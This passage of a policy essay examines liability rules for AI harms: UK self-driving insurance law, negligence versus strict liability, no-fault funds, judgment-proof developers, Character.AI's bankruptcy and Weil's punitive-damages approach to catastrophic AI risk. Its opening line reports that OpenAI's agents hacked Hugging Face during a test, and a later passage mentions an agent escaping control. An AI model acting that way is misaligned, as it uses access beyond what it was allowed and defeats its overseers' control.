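Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked during a test, could not claim under the product directive because it is a company. Reviving the withdrawn proposal would have helped a business in its position only if it could show that the developer was at fault. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers AI development and testing, which could go further.

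### The insurer pays first

In Britain, people injured by self-driving cars don't have to prove that the car was defective. Under the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. The victim can be a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone inside the car. A car is driving itself if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it, so the Act does not cover driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot.

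The insurer cannot avoid liability by showing that the developer was careful. If the car's owner ignored a safety-critical software update, the insurer can refuse to pay the owner. It must still pay an injured cyclist, but it can then recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

The cyclist has to show that the taxi caused the accident, and the shop's video may be enough for that. Nobody was inside, so the car was clearly driving itself. The missing log would matter much more if this had been a private car with its owner in the driver's seat, because without a record nobody could be sure whether the owner or the car was steering.

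Her compensation is again about $48,000. The Act lets a court divide fault between a machine and a careless cyclist by treating the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. The court can then compare the car's turn across a cycle lane with the cyclist's lack of a light, without deciding whether a car can be careless.

The insurer can recover from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist, but it has to prove what she would have had to prove. If it blames the developer, it has to work with the same unreadable log, and Britain's 1987 product liability law does not mention software. An insurer can afford experts and may see the same fault in many claims, so it is better placed than one cyclist to pursue a developer. But if the case looks expensive, it may raise the taxi company's premium instead.

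The insurer's duty has been in force since 21 April 2021, according to *Automated vehicles*, the current version of that part of the Act. But at first it applied only to vehicles on a government list, and the government had listed none when Parliament passed a second law three years later.

### A company that answers for how the car drives

The second law, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, covers permission to drive and continuing responsibility for safety. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* explains that no vehicle will be allowed to drive itself on UK roads unless the government has authorised it. Each authorised car must have a company responsible for it, typically the carmaker or the software developer, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*.

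Under the two Acts, the insurer pays the cyclist, but the authorised company must still answer to a regulator that can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. This partly meets Nissenbaum's objection that once someone has paid, nobody else has to answer. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who, much like the NTSB, investigate incidents to reduce future risks without assigning blame.

Most of this is still in preparation. The government aims to have self-driving vehicles on the roads by 2027, according to Highways News' *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. The part of the Act on permits for automated taxis and buses took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

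The government must also publish the safety principles it will use to authorise cars. According to the *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

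### Judging the car as a driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, propose that a "computer driver" should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. When a person runs a red light and hits someone, the court asks how they drove, and nobody has to explain how their brain works. Likewise, if a computer driver drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, the manufacturer would pay.

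This would turn an expensive argument about software into an ordinary traffic case. The cyclist would need the shop's video, and perhaps a witness, to show that a careful driver would have seen her and waited. She could again collect $48,000. The developer could not defend itself by showing that its cars have fewer accidents than human drivers do, just as a driver with a clean record is still liable for running a red light.

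The standard is easier to apply than Diamantis's comparison of an algorithm with an employee, because it depends on what the car did on the road, not on what its program "knew".

Its main weakness is that it gives victims no claim when a careful human could not have prevented the harm. Suppose a child runs into the road too suddenly for any human driver to stop, and the car's computer could have reacted in half the time a human needs but did not. The car drove no worse than a careful human, so the child's family would have to prove a defect instead. The standard is also of little use for machines whose work has no close human equivalent.

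California has adopted part of this idea for traffic rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself.

The law sets no fine for these violations and gives an injured person no new right to compensation. But the notices go to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend a company's permit. They can also reveal dangerous driving that has not caused a crash, which NHTSA's reporting order does not cover. Many violations will still go unrecorded, because a police officer has to see them or learn of them another way.

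### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A court can also drop the comparison with a human. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner had to pay for flooding a neighbour's mine when a reservoir built by his contractors burst, although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting. According to the American Law Institute's summary of the law, the activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

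Robotaxis do not fit this rule well. Courts do not generally treat ordinary driving as abnormally dangerous, and if Waymo's own crash figures are roughly right, its cars are safer than human-driven ones. The rule would fit better if an AI system could cause a disaster despite its developer's best efforts, but a developer may not know whether its system is that dangerous until it causes harm.

Legislators can impose strict liability without asking how dangerous an activity is. German law makes the keeper of any car, in this case the taxi company, liable for injuries the car causes in operation, unless force majeure caused them. The EU directive leaves such rules in place, so a cyclist in Germany could claim from the taxi company without mentioning software. She would still receive less because she had no light.

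Strict liability is most useful when the cause of the harm is obvious. In *Embodied AI*, a paper about robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) ask how a patient could collect damages if a highly autonomous surgical robot removed a healthy organ by mistake. That patient could easily show what caused the harm, but a patient who became seriously ill three weeks after robotic surgery might need the robot's log to show that the surgery caused the illness.

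### Compensation from a fund

A no-fault fund can pay without identifying a responsible company. Since 1974, New Zealand has covered almost everyone who suffers an accidental injury, and in return people generally cannot sue for compensation. The scheme pays for treatment and up to 80 per cent of lost earnings. On those terms, the cyclist would receive $30,000 for her medical bills and $16,000 for her wages, or $46,000 in total. Her light would not affect the payment, but she would receive nothing for pain unless she had a lasting impairment.

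The US fund for vaccine injuries, which began work in 1988, can pay people even when the cause of their injury is uncertain. The government publishes a table of injuries and time limits. If someone develops a listed injury within the listed time after a vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless there is evidence of another cause. The money comes from a tax on each vaccine dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the dose prevents. Anyone with an unlisted injury has to prove that the vaccine caused it, which can take years.

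In 2019 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a fund to compensate people for bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles. Levies on the manufacturers would finance the fund, which would replace most lawsuits. The cyclist could then claim without having to produce a log, prove a defect or compare the vehicle with a human driver.

The EU directive has a narrower provision that lets member states pay victims of defective products from a compensation scheme if the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or if nobody can be held liable. Such a scheme is optional and should preferably not use public money, and victims may still have to show that the product was defective.

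### Paying without finding out why

All of these arrangements could pay the cyclist while leaving the same fault in every other taxi. A fund that pays on proof of injury doesn't need to look for the fault, and an insurer may decide that an investigation costs too much.

The EU directive does the most to produce information, because a developer that withholds evidence risks having a court presume against it. It also requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, which the European Commission will collect in a public database. But a case that settles leaves no judgment to publish, and disclosure can't recover data that a car never recorded. A separate investigator is a better remedy, because it can examine the fleet while the cyclist is already receiving compensation.

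### Making blameless companies pay

A developer might have to pay even though it did everything it reasonably could, which is another objection to this kind of liability. But the payment need not express blame, and without it the cyclist, who gained nothing from the taxi, bears the loss. If a fleet of 5,000 taxis causes five such injuries a year, full compensation costs $300,000 a year, or $60 per taxi.

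The EU has partly accepted the objection. A manufacturer is not liable if it can prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence resembles Matthias's argument that nobody could foresee what a learning machine would do, but it is narrower because it depends on the best available knowledge. A developer that did not test its taxi at dusk cannot rely on its own ignorance. Member states may depart from the defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith reports that Germany will keep it for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

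### Risks that insurers cannot price

Insurance works best when there are many past claims and accidents happen independently. Robotaxis are beginning to build up a record of claims, which a company with a new kind of robot lacks. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers and found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.

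Shared software makes it harder to assume that injuries are independent. If each of the 5,000 taxis independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone in a year, an insurer would see more than 15 injuries in a year less than once in 10,000 years, so $900,000 would almost always cover a year's claims. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a faulty update that makes every taxi injure someone. The average is still five injuries a year, but the insurer may owe $300 million at once.

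Insurers can respond by limiting or refusing coverage. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that several had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. The EU directive does not let a company limit what it owes an injured person, so a developer without enough insurance could go bankrupt before it has paid everyone. The Commission must report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available.

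The US nuclear industry shares this kind of risk through a pool. Each large reactor's owner buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the owners contribute, up to a legal limit. AI developers could do the same, but careful developers would have to help pay for careless ones' accidents. They would therefore have good reason to demand a say in how the others test their systems.

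## How each rule changes what a developer spends on safety

Economists compare liability rules by asking how much care each would lead a developer to take. Suppose a developer spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. If it expects to pay *D* when an accident happens, its cheapest choice is the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *D*

The cost to everyone, including victims, is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*, where *h* is the harm an accident does. A developer that expects to pay less than *h* for an accident therefore tends to spend too little on safety.

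In an invented example, a developer runs an AI service that could cause an accident costing other people $100 million. Each year the developer can spend nothing on safety, $1 million on basic tests, or $3 million on thorough tests and a backup safety system.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident in a year | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
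| $1 million | 4% | $4 million | $5 million |
| $3 million | 1% | $1 million | $4 million |

Thorough care is best, because the last $2 million of spending prevents $3 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, a developer that always has to pay for harm, and can afford to, bears the full amount in the last column, so it spends the $3 million on thorough care.

If the law punishes only the operator, or the machine, *D* is zero. The developer's totals are then $0, $1 million and $3 million, and it spends nothing. The same happens if a contract makes a customer pay for every accident. A no-fault fund that charges all developers the same levy pays the victims but adds an equal amount to each total, so it gives the developer no reason to take care. A levy would give it a reason only if the charge rose with each developer's accident record.

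A regulator can create the same incentive as a court. If an accident would lead to a suspension that costs the developer $100 million in lost business, the developer again spends $3 million on safety, although the victims receive nothing.

The model assumes that developers care only about money. Real developers also worry about their reputation and perhaps about hurting people, so they may take more care than the model predicts.

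### How much care, and how much activity

Under negligence, if the court requires thorough care, a developer that takes it owes nothing, so the totals are $10 million, $5 million and $3 million. The developer makes the same choice as under strict liability but no longer pays for the accidents that happen despite its care.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules only on how well they reduce accident losses. He left out fairness between rich and poor, and assumed that the legal system costs nothing to run and that nobody minds risk for its own sake. In his model, both rules can produce the right level of care, but under negligence a careful developer does too much of the activity because it ignores the harm that its care doesn't prevent.

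Suppose the developer could launch in four cities, each with the same risk and the same choices of care. Before paying for care or accidents, it would earn $8 million, $5 million, $3.5 million and $2 million a year from the four cities. Under negligence each city costs it $3 million a year, so it launches in three. Under strict liability each costs it $4 million, so it launches in two. The third city brings in $3.5 million at a total cost of $4 million, but under negligence the victims bear $1 million of that cost.

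This argument assumes that the developer's earnings measure the whole benefit of the service. If customers in the third city gain $1 million beyond what they pay, the launch is worthwhile, but strict liability prevents it. Robotaxis may be an example, since nobody pays Waymo for any injuries its cars prevent.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to limit strict liability to uncommon activities, and the example of an AI service supports him. If the service causes $1 million of expected harm in each city, it does so whether it operates in one city or a thousand. Under the courts' rule, it could escape strict liability by becoming common, just as its total harm became large.

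A negligence rule also works only if the court knows how much care is enough. If judges accept $1 million because other developers spend that much, this developer will spend $1 million and owe nothing. Courts seem likely to make that mistake with AI, since there is often no agreed standard of care and the developer knows far more about its system than a judge does. Even if the court sets the right standard, victims must prove that the developer fell short of it. If they succeed only 40 per cent of the time, the totals become $4 million, $2.6 million and $3 million, and the developer chooses basic care.

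Under strict liability the developer does this comparison itself, using what it knows. But someone still has to connect the accident to the developer.

### When half the harms go untraced

Suppose victims can trace only half of these accidents to the developer, perhaps because logs are missing or because they never learn that an AI system was involved. The developer then expects to pay $50 million per accident. Its totals fall to $5 million, $3 million and $3.5 million, so it chooses basic care. This saves it $500,000 a year but adds $3 million a year to the expected harm.

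Doubling the damages to $200 million restores the original totals, so the developer again chooses thorough care. In general, if victims can trace a fraction *q* of harms, the court should multiply damages by 1/*q*. If they can trace one in ten, the award for a $100 million harm should be $1 billion.

This gives damages beyond the victim's loss a purpose unrelated to blame. A conscientious developer and a careless one would need the same multiplier if their accidents were equally hard to trace. Florida law instead ties such damages to serious fault, as *Benavides* illustrates.

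One drawback of a multiplier is that the court has to estimate how many accidents nobody traced. Another is that victims who can trace their accidents collect twice their loss, while the others collect nothing. Tracing every accident would have the same effect on the developer and let all the victims claim.

### When the developer cannot pay

Higher damages, like the fines Coffee discussed, have no further effect once they exceed what a developer owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used the term "judgment proof" for any person or firm that cannot pay in full what a court says they owe.

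Suppose victims can trace every accident, but the developer has only $30 million to pay them. Its expected annual costs at the three levels of care are $3 million, $2.2 million and $3.3 million, so it chooses basic care. Doubling the damages wouldn't change that choice, because an accident would cost the developer $30 million either way. The developer also has too much reason to expand. It would launch in any city that earned it more than $2.2 million a year, even though basic care and the expected harm together cost $5 million.

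Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish between injurers whom nobody catches and injurers who cannot pay, which earlier writers had tended to treat as one problem. What the developer expects to pay depends on both:

*D* = *q* × (the damages or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller)

| Harms traced | Damages per accident | Developer's assets | *D* | Totals with $0, $1 million and $3 million of care | Developer spends |
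|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100 million | Ample | $100 million | 10, 5, 4 | $3 million |
| Half | $100 million | Ample | $50 million | 5, 3, 3.5 | $1 million |
| Half | $200 million | Ample | $100 million | 10, 5, 4 | $3 million |
| All | $100 million | $30 million | $30 million | 3, 2.2, 3.3 | $1 million |
| All | $200 million | $30 million | $30 million | 3, 2.2, 3.3 | $1 million |
| Half | $200 million | $30 million | $15 million | 1.5, 1.6, 3.15 | Nothing |

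A developer's financial incentive to take care depends on the chance that harm will be traced to the developer, multiplied by the penalty that would follow. A weakness in either therefore reduces the effect of the other. The incentive disappears if even a perfect record leads to no penalty, or if nobody can ever show who caused the harm, however large the penalty.

Raising damages and tracing more accidents can have different effects, though. For the developer in the last row, doubling the damages achieves nothing, but tracing every accident would double what it expects to pay and move it from no care to basic care. Better records are therefore most useful for developers whose behavior larger awards wouldn't change.

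Under strict liability, basic care in this example is worth paying for once *D* exceeds about $17 million, and thorough care once it exceeds about $67 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes thorough care owes nothing, so it needs only $50 million in assets to prefer thorough care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) also finds that the two rules create different incentives when the injurer cannot pay. For a start-up with $60 million, negligence would work better than strict liability, provided that courts could recognise thorough care.

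This limit does not apply to prison, which strengthens the case for punishing executives of small companies. But a prosecutor has to trace the harm to a person, not only to the company.

### The temptation to keep poor records

Developers partly decide how traceable their accidents are. A wealthy developer pays $4 million a year in care and expected damages if victims can always trace its accidents. If keeping poor logs halved the chance of tracing, the developer could switch to basic care and pay only $3 million. Poor logs would save it $1 million a year, or $5 million if courts multiplied damages by ten.

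The rules discourage different kinds of record. Negligence and punitive damages make it risky to keep emails and reports that show what people knew. In the delivery robot case, the two reports of near misses at dusk made the manager look guilty. Under strict liability, such reports do not affect whether the developer owes compensation, so engineers can write down their doubts more freely, somewhat as pilots can under protected reporting. But the robot's own log still matters, because it may show that the robot caused the injury.

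The obvious remedy is for courts to presume that a developer caused the harm whenever it lacks a log it should have kept. A missing log would then cost the developer as much as an incriminating one. The EU's new presumption for withheld evidence covers only evidence that the developer has, so it needs a separate rule on what developers must record. Fines for hiding facts, like the ones Cruise paid, have the same purpose.

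The temptation is weaker than these figures imply, because developers need records too. An engineer can't fix a fault without knowing what the system did, and a good log may prove that somebody else caused the accident.

### Small aircraft after the liability ended

The best evidence on how liability changes behaviour comes from other industries. The US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 exempted the makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cut-off to estimate how liability affects accidents. An aircraft does not suddenly become safer at 18 years, so a change in accidents at that age probably results from the change in liability.

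*Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Tabarrok, 2013) reports that the end of aircraft manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 per cent in the probability of an accident. The likely reason is that owners and pilots took more care once they or their families could no longer claim against the manufacturer.

This does not show that manufacturers would be just as careful without liability. They had built these aircraft decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the behaviour of owners and pilots. An AI developer can keep updating its product, so removing its liability would also weaken its reason to fix faults.

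The finding applies best to people who use an AI system, can prevent accidents with it and are likely to get hurt themselves, such as drivers who use driver assistance. It has little bearing on pedestrians, who already have good reason to avoid a robot and cannot inspect its software.

Liability can also make an industry less safe by keeping old products in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the liability expenses of the US small aircraft industry rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90 per cent fall in sales of new aircraft to this rise. The fall left pilots flying older planes, and they estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

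Liability may not have caused the whole fall in sales, since the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and high interest rates. But the mechanism is plausible for AI. If liability makes robotaxis expensive, people will keep driving themselves. It is less plausible for a service that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can replace the old version for everyone at once.

### Medical devices and the fear of lawsuits

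In medicine, suppliers' liability seems to have reduced innovation by other companies. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sharp increase in the liability risk facing US companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Their difference-in-differences method compared how an affected group changed with how an unaffected group changed over the same period. Innovation in implants fell substantially, but patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not change significantly.

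The parallel with AI is fairly close. A model developer may supply thousands of companies, some of which use its model for risky work such as diagnosing patients. If the developer could be liable for a $100 million accident at a customer that pays it $50,000 a year, it might refuse to serve medical companies. Joint and several liability would make refusal more likely. One difference is that a model developer can monitor how customers use a model on its servers and impose conditions, so it has options besides refusing.

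Lawsuits can discourage companies from introducing new products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) combines data on lawsuits with data on the new products of leading medical device firms. After litigation, the defendants introduced fewer new products, and so did other firms in the same device categories. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting.

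This suggests that firms became more reluctant to sell new devices but did not stop inventing them. Counting product launches can't show whether patients were worse off, because the missing products may have been useful, dangerous or both. AI developers release new versions much more often than device makers do, so delaying a release for another month of tests may harm patients and other users less than delaying a device would. But a developer might postpone updates that fix faults if each update exposes it to new claims.

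### Does punishing companies deter them?

Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie (2016), in *What works?*, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. They sorted these into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of several measures. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant effect.

One explanation, from the accident model, is that a company that rarely gets caught discounts even a large penalty because it is unlikely to face it. An inspector makes getting caught more likely and can find a problem before anyone is hurt. Cruise's changes after its crash fit this explanation, since it made them under a regulator's suspension and before either fine.

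The evidence is too weak to conclude that sanctions do nothing. A failure to find a significant effect may only mean that the studies were few or measured different things. 3ie, a non-profit that assesses research, has low confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues. It has high confidence in an earlier review by an overlapping team, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014). However, the search for studies in that review dates from 2012, long before today's AI companies existed.

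Both reviews are also about crime, which most AI accidents don't involve. They are more relevant to whether a company falsifies its reports or ignores a safety order than to how much it spends on testing at dusk.

### Character.AI runs out of money

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI and was the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Its filing listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

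The lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy but probably did not cause it alone. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blames its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It also cites figures from a declaration by the chief executive, as reported by 404 Media. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

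At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the chatbot platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the platform bid was cash. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

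The company is asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyers can generally run the service without taking on the company's old debts, and people with earlier claims have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale. That money normally goes first to lenders with a right to particular assets and to the costs of the bankruptcy, so injured people may receive only part of what the company owes them.

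Character.AI had agreed to settle four cases besides *Garcia*. The first bankruptcy documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not cover what will happen to the lawsuits against the company. Some families may be able to claim from someone other than Character.AI. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Google made a $2.7 billion deal involving Character.AI in 2024 and rehired its founders weeks before Megan Garcia sued. Her suit named Google and both founders as well as the company.

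Character.AI became more cautious after the lawsuits began. It added messages directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, Egypt Independent reports. Liability probably contributed to these changes, but bad publicity and an investigation by US senators may have too.

The company had less incentive to spend on safety earlier, when it was designing the service. A start-up that loses money every month may not exist by the time a court orders it to pay. If its managers see an even chance that it will have failed by then, *D* falls by half, just as it does when half of all harms go untraced.

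### Compulsory insurance

Legislators can require developers to buy liability insurance if they could not otherwise pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, shows that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it, and to weaken care if they cannot.

Now suppose the developer with $30 million has to insure the whole $100 million. If the insurer can check the developer's tests and sets the premium equal to the expected claims, the premium is $10 million with no care, $4 million with basic care and $1 million with thorough care. With the cost of care added, the totals are again $10 million, $5 million and $4 million, so the developer chooses thorough care.

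If the insurer cannot see how much the developer spends on care, the premium does not depend on it, so the developer spends nothing. The insurer comes to expect this and charges $10 million. Victims now get full compensation, but the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, up from 4 per cent when the developer was uninsured and had its own $30 million at stake. If the policy made the developer pay the first $30 million of any claim, it would take basic care again.

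Insurance depends on tracing that happens before anyone gets hurt. The insurer needs test results, reports of near misses, and a way to check that the developer reported both honestly.

Shavell is also concerned that these requirements may keep out developers with few assets. In the example, insurance and thorough care cost $4 million a year, so a start-up that earns $3 million would have to close. Closing it is a good result if the service is worth only $3 million, but a bad one if its customers gain much more than they pay.

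Insurers may also refuse to sell the policies, and some already want to exclude AI-related claims. An exclusion may make a rich developer more careful, because it has to pay for accidents with its own money, but a poor developer without cover becomes judgment-proof. If a law requires insurance that nobody sells, it amounts to a ban, unless the government or a pool of developers provides the cover.

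### Harms too large for anyone to pay

No company could pay for an accident that killed millions of people, and after human extinction there would be no court to sue in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, considers this the main weakness of current US liability law. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He would therefore use punitive damages to charge developers for part of that risk when a smaller accident happens.

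Suppose that for every thousand of the $100 million accidents in the example, one catastrophe would cost $100 billion, which the developer could not pay. Each accident then represents another $100 million of expected harm ($100 billion divided by 1,000). A court that added $100 million in punitive damages to the $100 million in compensation would make the developer pay for both risks. The developer's yearly total would rise from $4 million to $5 million with thorough care, and from $5 million to $9 million with basic care, giving it a much stronger reason to choose thorough care.

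This works only if the developer can pay the $200 million. Weil therefore combines punitive damages with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Nobody knows whether the right ratio is one in a thousand or one in a million. A court would have to estimate it for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and the punitive damages would depend on that estimate. At one in a million, they would be $100,000.

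Developers might also prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely. For example, a developer could train its agent never to delete a customer's files, which would spare the developer many lawsuits but wouldn't make the agent less likely to escape its control. Weil concedes that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This limit is sensible, but it gives the court another hard question, which is how much precautions that nobody took would have reduced that risk.

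In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that legislators would adopt them. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung object instead that liability has an important but limited role and should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate the most advanced AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that the central policy problem is that developers do not bear the risks they create, and that liability addresses this directly.

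Weil's proposal is most convincing for dangers that cause smaller accidents first. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, a court has no earlier case in which to charge the developer for that risk, and a developer that doubts it will ever face such a case has little reason to prepare. A regulator that requires $3 million of testing before launch doesn't have to wait for an accident or consider the developer's assets. But the regulator has to know that $3 million is the right amount to spend on testing, whereas strict liability leaves that judgment to the developer.
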